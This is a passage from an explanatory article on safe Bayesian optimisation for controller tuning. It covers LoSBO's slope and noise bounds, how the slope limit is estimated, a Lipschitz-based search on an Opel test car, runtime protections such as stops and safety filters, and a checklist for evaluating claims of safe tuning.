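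On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of searches and reached 90.9% of the best possible score, more than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. The absence of violations follows from the proof, since the researchers calculated L from each test function and added 10%. The tests therefore reveal more about performance than safety, and they show that LoSBO can be less cautious than a calculated confidence bound when L is known that well. LoSBO has not been proven to explore everything it safely could, and the researchers suspect that it won't in some unusual cases.

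LoSBO also takes each noisy measurement separately instead of averaging repeated ones as a Gaussian process does, which can be a serious drawback. On the AR.Drone, the angular velocity noise was assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.1 rad/s, so a reasonable noise bound E would be 0.3. If the true margin is 0.1, only a measurement above 0.3 adds new settings to the safe set, and that happens in about one flight in 44.

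False readings are a greater danger because LoSBO never removes a setting from its safe set. One measurement that is too good by more than E can therefore admit unsafe settings permanently. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true noise bound, but their purpose is to prevent false alarms, in which a safe setting near the limit produces a measurement that looks like a violation.

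### Where the slope limit comes from

L is also a guess, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that an engineer can reason about it because a slope has a physical meaning. L limits how much the overshoot, for example, can change when a gain changes by 0.1. They suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Anyone who uses a Gaussian process also guesses a slope, though less openly, because the steepest change that is likely under the kernel depends on κ divided by the length scale.

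Methods for estimating L from measurements exist, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for this purpose because the measurements would themselves have to be safe. Such an estimate can also be much too low, as the ideal one-metre step shows. Suppose the limit on overshoot is 5 cm, and the engineer has tried damping ratios of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which overshoot by 0, 0.2 and 1.5 cm. The steepest slope in these data is 13 cm per unit of damping ratio. At 0.8 the overshoot is 3.5 cm below the limit, so with L = 13 the search may lower the damping ratio by 0.27, to 0.53, where the overshoot is 14 cm.

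Doubling the estimate as a precaution still allows a damping ratio of 0.67, which gives an overshoot of 6 cm. The steepest slope among the safe settings is 41 cm per unit, and it occurs at the limit, where the engineer has no data. Steeper slopes beyond the limit don't matter in a continuous range, because the search would have to cross the limit to reach them. Many safety quantities get worse faster as the machine approaches instability, so estimates of L based on gentle settings will often be too low.

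A simulation can include the dangerous settings, which makes it a better source for L than cautious experiments. But the simulated function can still differ in steepness from the real one. On Manzoni and Lovera's quadrotor, the tracking error at 2 m/s was almost twice as large in flight as in simulation. If L were underestimated by the same factor, the allowed steps would be almost twice as long as they should be.

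### The slope limit on a real car

For the Opel searches, Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L and E. Before the track tests they compared it with SafeOpt-MC in simulation, with one, two and three controller settings and 100 runs of each experiment. Neither method broke a limit, so the comparison gives no evidence that the slope limit was safer on this problem.

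The standard version also performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. A version that chose the next setting while the car was still driving its lap did better with two and three settings. Fitting the length scales during the search doesn't endanger safety in this method, but it made the results more variable and helped only slightly in one case.

For the simulations, the researchers estimated L by evaluating a grid of settings and drawing on their knowledge of the car. For the real car, they relied on expert judgement and what they had learned from the simulations. They scaled every setting to run from 0 to 1. Over that full range, they allowed the largest sideways error to change by up to 4 m in the first search, which tuned one setting, and by up to 10 m in the second, which tuned three. They allowed the yaw rate to change by up to 1.5 rad/s in both searches.

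These numbers determine how fast a search can move. Suppose the largest sideways error in a lap is 1 m, leaving a margin of 1 m, and E is 0.1 m as in the simulations. This constraint then allows the next setting to be up to 0.9/4 = 0.23 of the range away with the first value of L, and 0.09 with the second. The yaw-rate constraint was stricter. Its E in the simulations was 0.1 rad/s, half of the 0.2 rad/s limit, so a run that peaked above 0.1 rad/s could not add any settings to the safe set.

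The searches on the car had no violations, which shows that the method is practical on a real vehicle. But the chosen values of L may still have been too low, because a search that never reaches the steep part of the function can stay within its limits even then.

### Protection while the machine is running

Any of these assumptions can fail, so a machine also needs protection against mistakes in the search. This protection acts during an experiment and doesn't rely on the learned model of g.

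| Protection | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the run when a signal passes a trip level | Growing oscillation, excessive speed or current | Failures faster than the stop, and dangers with no sensor |
| Switching to a known controller | Bad gains, while the machine is still recoverable | Broken hardware, or a state the known controller can't recover from |
| A filter that overrides dangerous commands | Commands that would lead to a foreseeable collision | Dangers missing from the filter's own model, and false position readings |
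| Nets, mats and tethers | Falls and collisions, whatever their cause | Overheating, worn gears and damage from vibration |

A stop has to take effect before the hardware is damaged. Suppose a quadrotor's rocking grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.2 s, the software triggers a stop at 1 rad/s, and damage begins at 3 rad/s. The rocking takes 0.22 s to grow from 1 to 3 rad/s, which is about 15 samples at 70 per second. Detection, communication and the motors' response all have to fit into that time. The stop itself also has to be safe. A cart can cut its motor, but a quadrotor that cuts its motors 1 m above the floor lands at 4.4 m/s.

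For an aircraft, the better response is usually to switch to a controller that is known to work, such as the one the search started from. The switch must leave enough room to stop. At 2 m/s, a quadrotor limited to 20° of tilt brakes at about 3.6 m/s² and needs 0.56 m to stop. If the switch takes 0.2 s, the vehicle travels another 0.4 m first, so the switch has to start almost a metre before the point where the vehicle must stop. The known controller also has to be able to recover the vehicle from its state at the switch. Thirty good flights from rest don't show that it can recover a vehicle that is tilted by 49° and moving fast.

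A safety filter checks every command before it reaches the motors. If the machine could still stop in time after following the command, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that keeps a safe stop possible. The filter doesn't need any information about the controller settings, but it needs a correct estimate of how hard the machine can brake. If the quadrotor in the example can really brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 0.8 m to stop instead of 0.56 m, and the filter acts too late.

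Physical barriers don't depend on a model, but a tether can change the experiment. If it carries part of the vehicle's weight, gains that would let the vehicle sink without it may look acceptable.

Stops and filters can also make unsafe settings look safe. When a filter prevents a collision, the recorded distance to the wall never falls below the clearance, so g stays positive. The search may then continue towards even worse settings, and the controller it recommends may be safe only with the filter on. The engineer should therefore record every intervention and treat that run as a violation, even if g stayed positive.

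### A checklist for claims of safe tuning

1. Find out whether the claim is a guarantee or a count. If 30 trials had no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% per trial, at 95% confidence.
2. Look for the multiplier. If it is a constant, the theorem doesn't apply. If someone calculated it, ask where B came from.
3. Check that the engineer fixed the length scales before the first trial, and on what evidence. Then recalculate the safe set from the log with the length scales halved. If many of the trials would no longer have qualified, safety depended heavily on that choice.
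4. For a method based on slopes, compare every pair of trials in the log. If two measured margins differ by more than L times the distance between the settings plus 2E, then L or E was too small. Passing this test doesn't prove that they were large enough.
5. Compare the assumed noise with the spread of repeated runs, including some near the limit, and look for missing or false readings.
6. Ask how often the starting setting had run on this machine, and with what margin. A safe run in simulation isn't enough.
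7. Repeat the starting setting after the search. If its margin has changed by more than the noise explains, the machine changed during tuning, and the early data may no longer be valid.
8. Ask about searches that the report leaves out. If the engineer found a good multiplier or length scale by trial and error, violations in those earlier attempts belong in the count.
9. Count every emergency stop, filter override and human intervention as a violation.
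10. Check that the final controller ran without the net, tether or filter if it will have to work without them, and at the speeds and loads it will meet in use.
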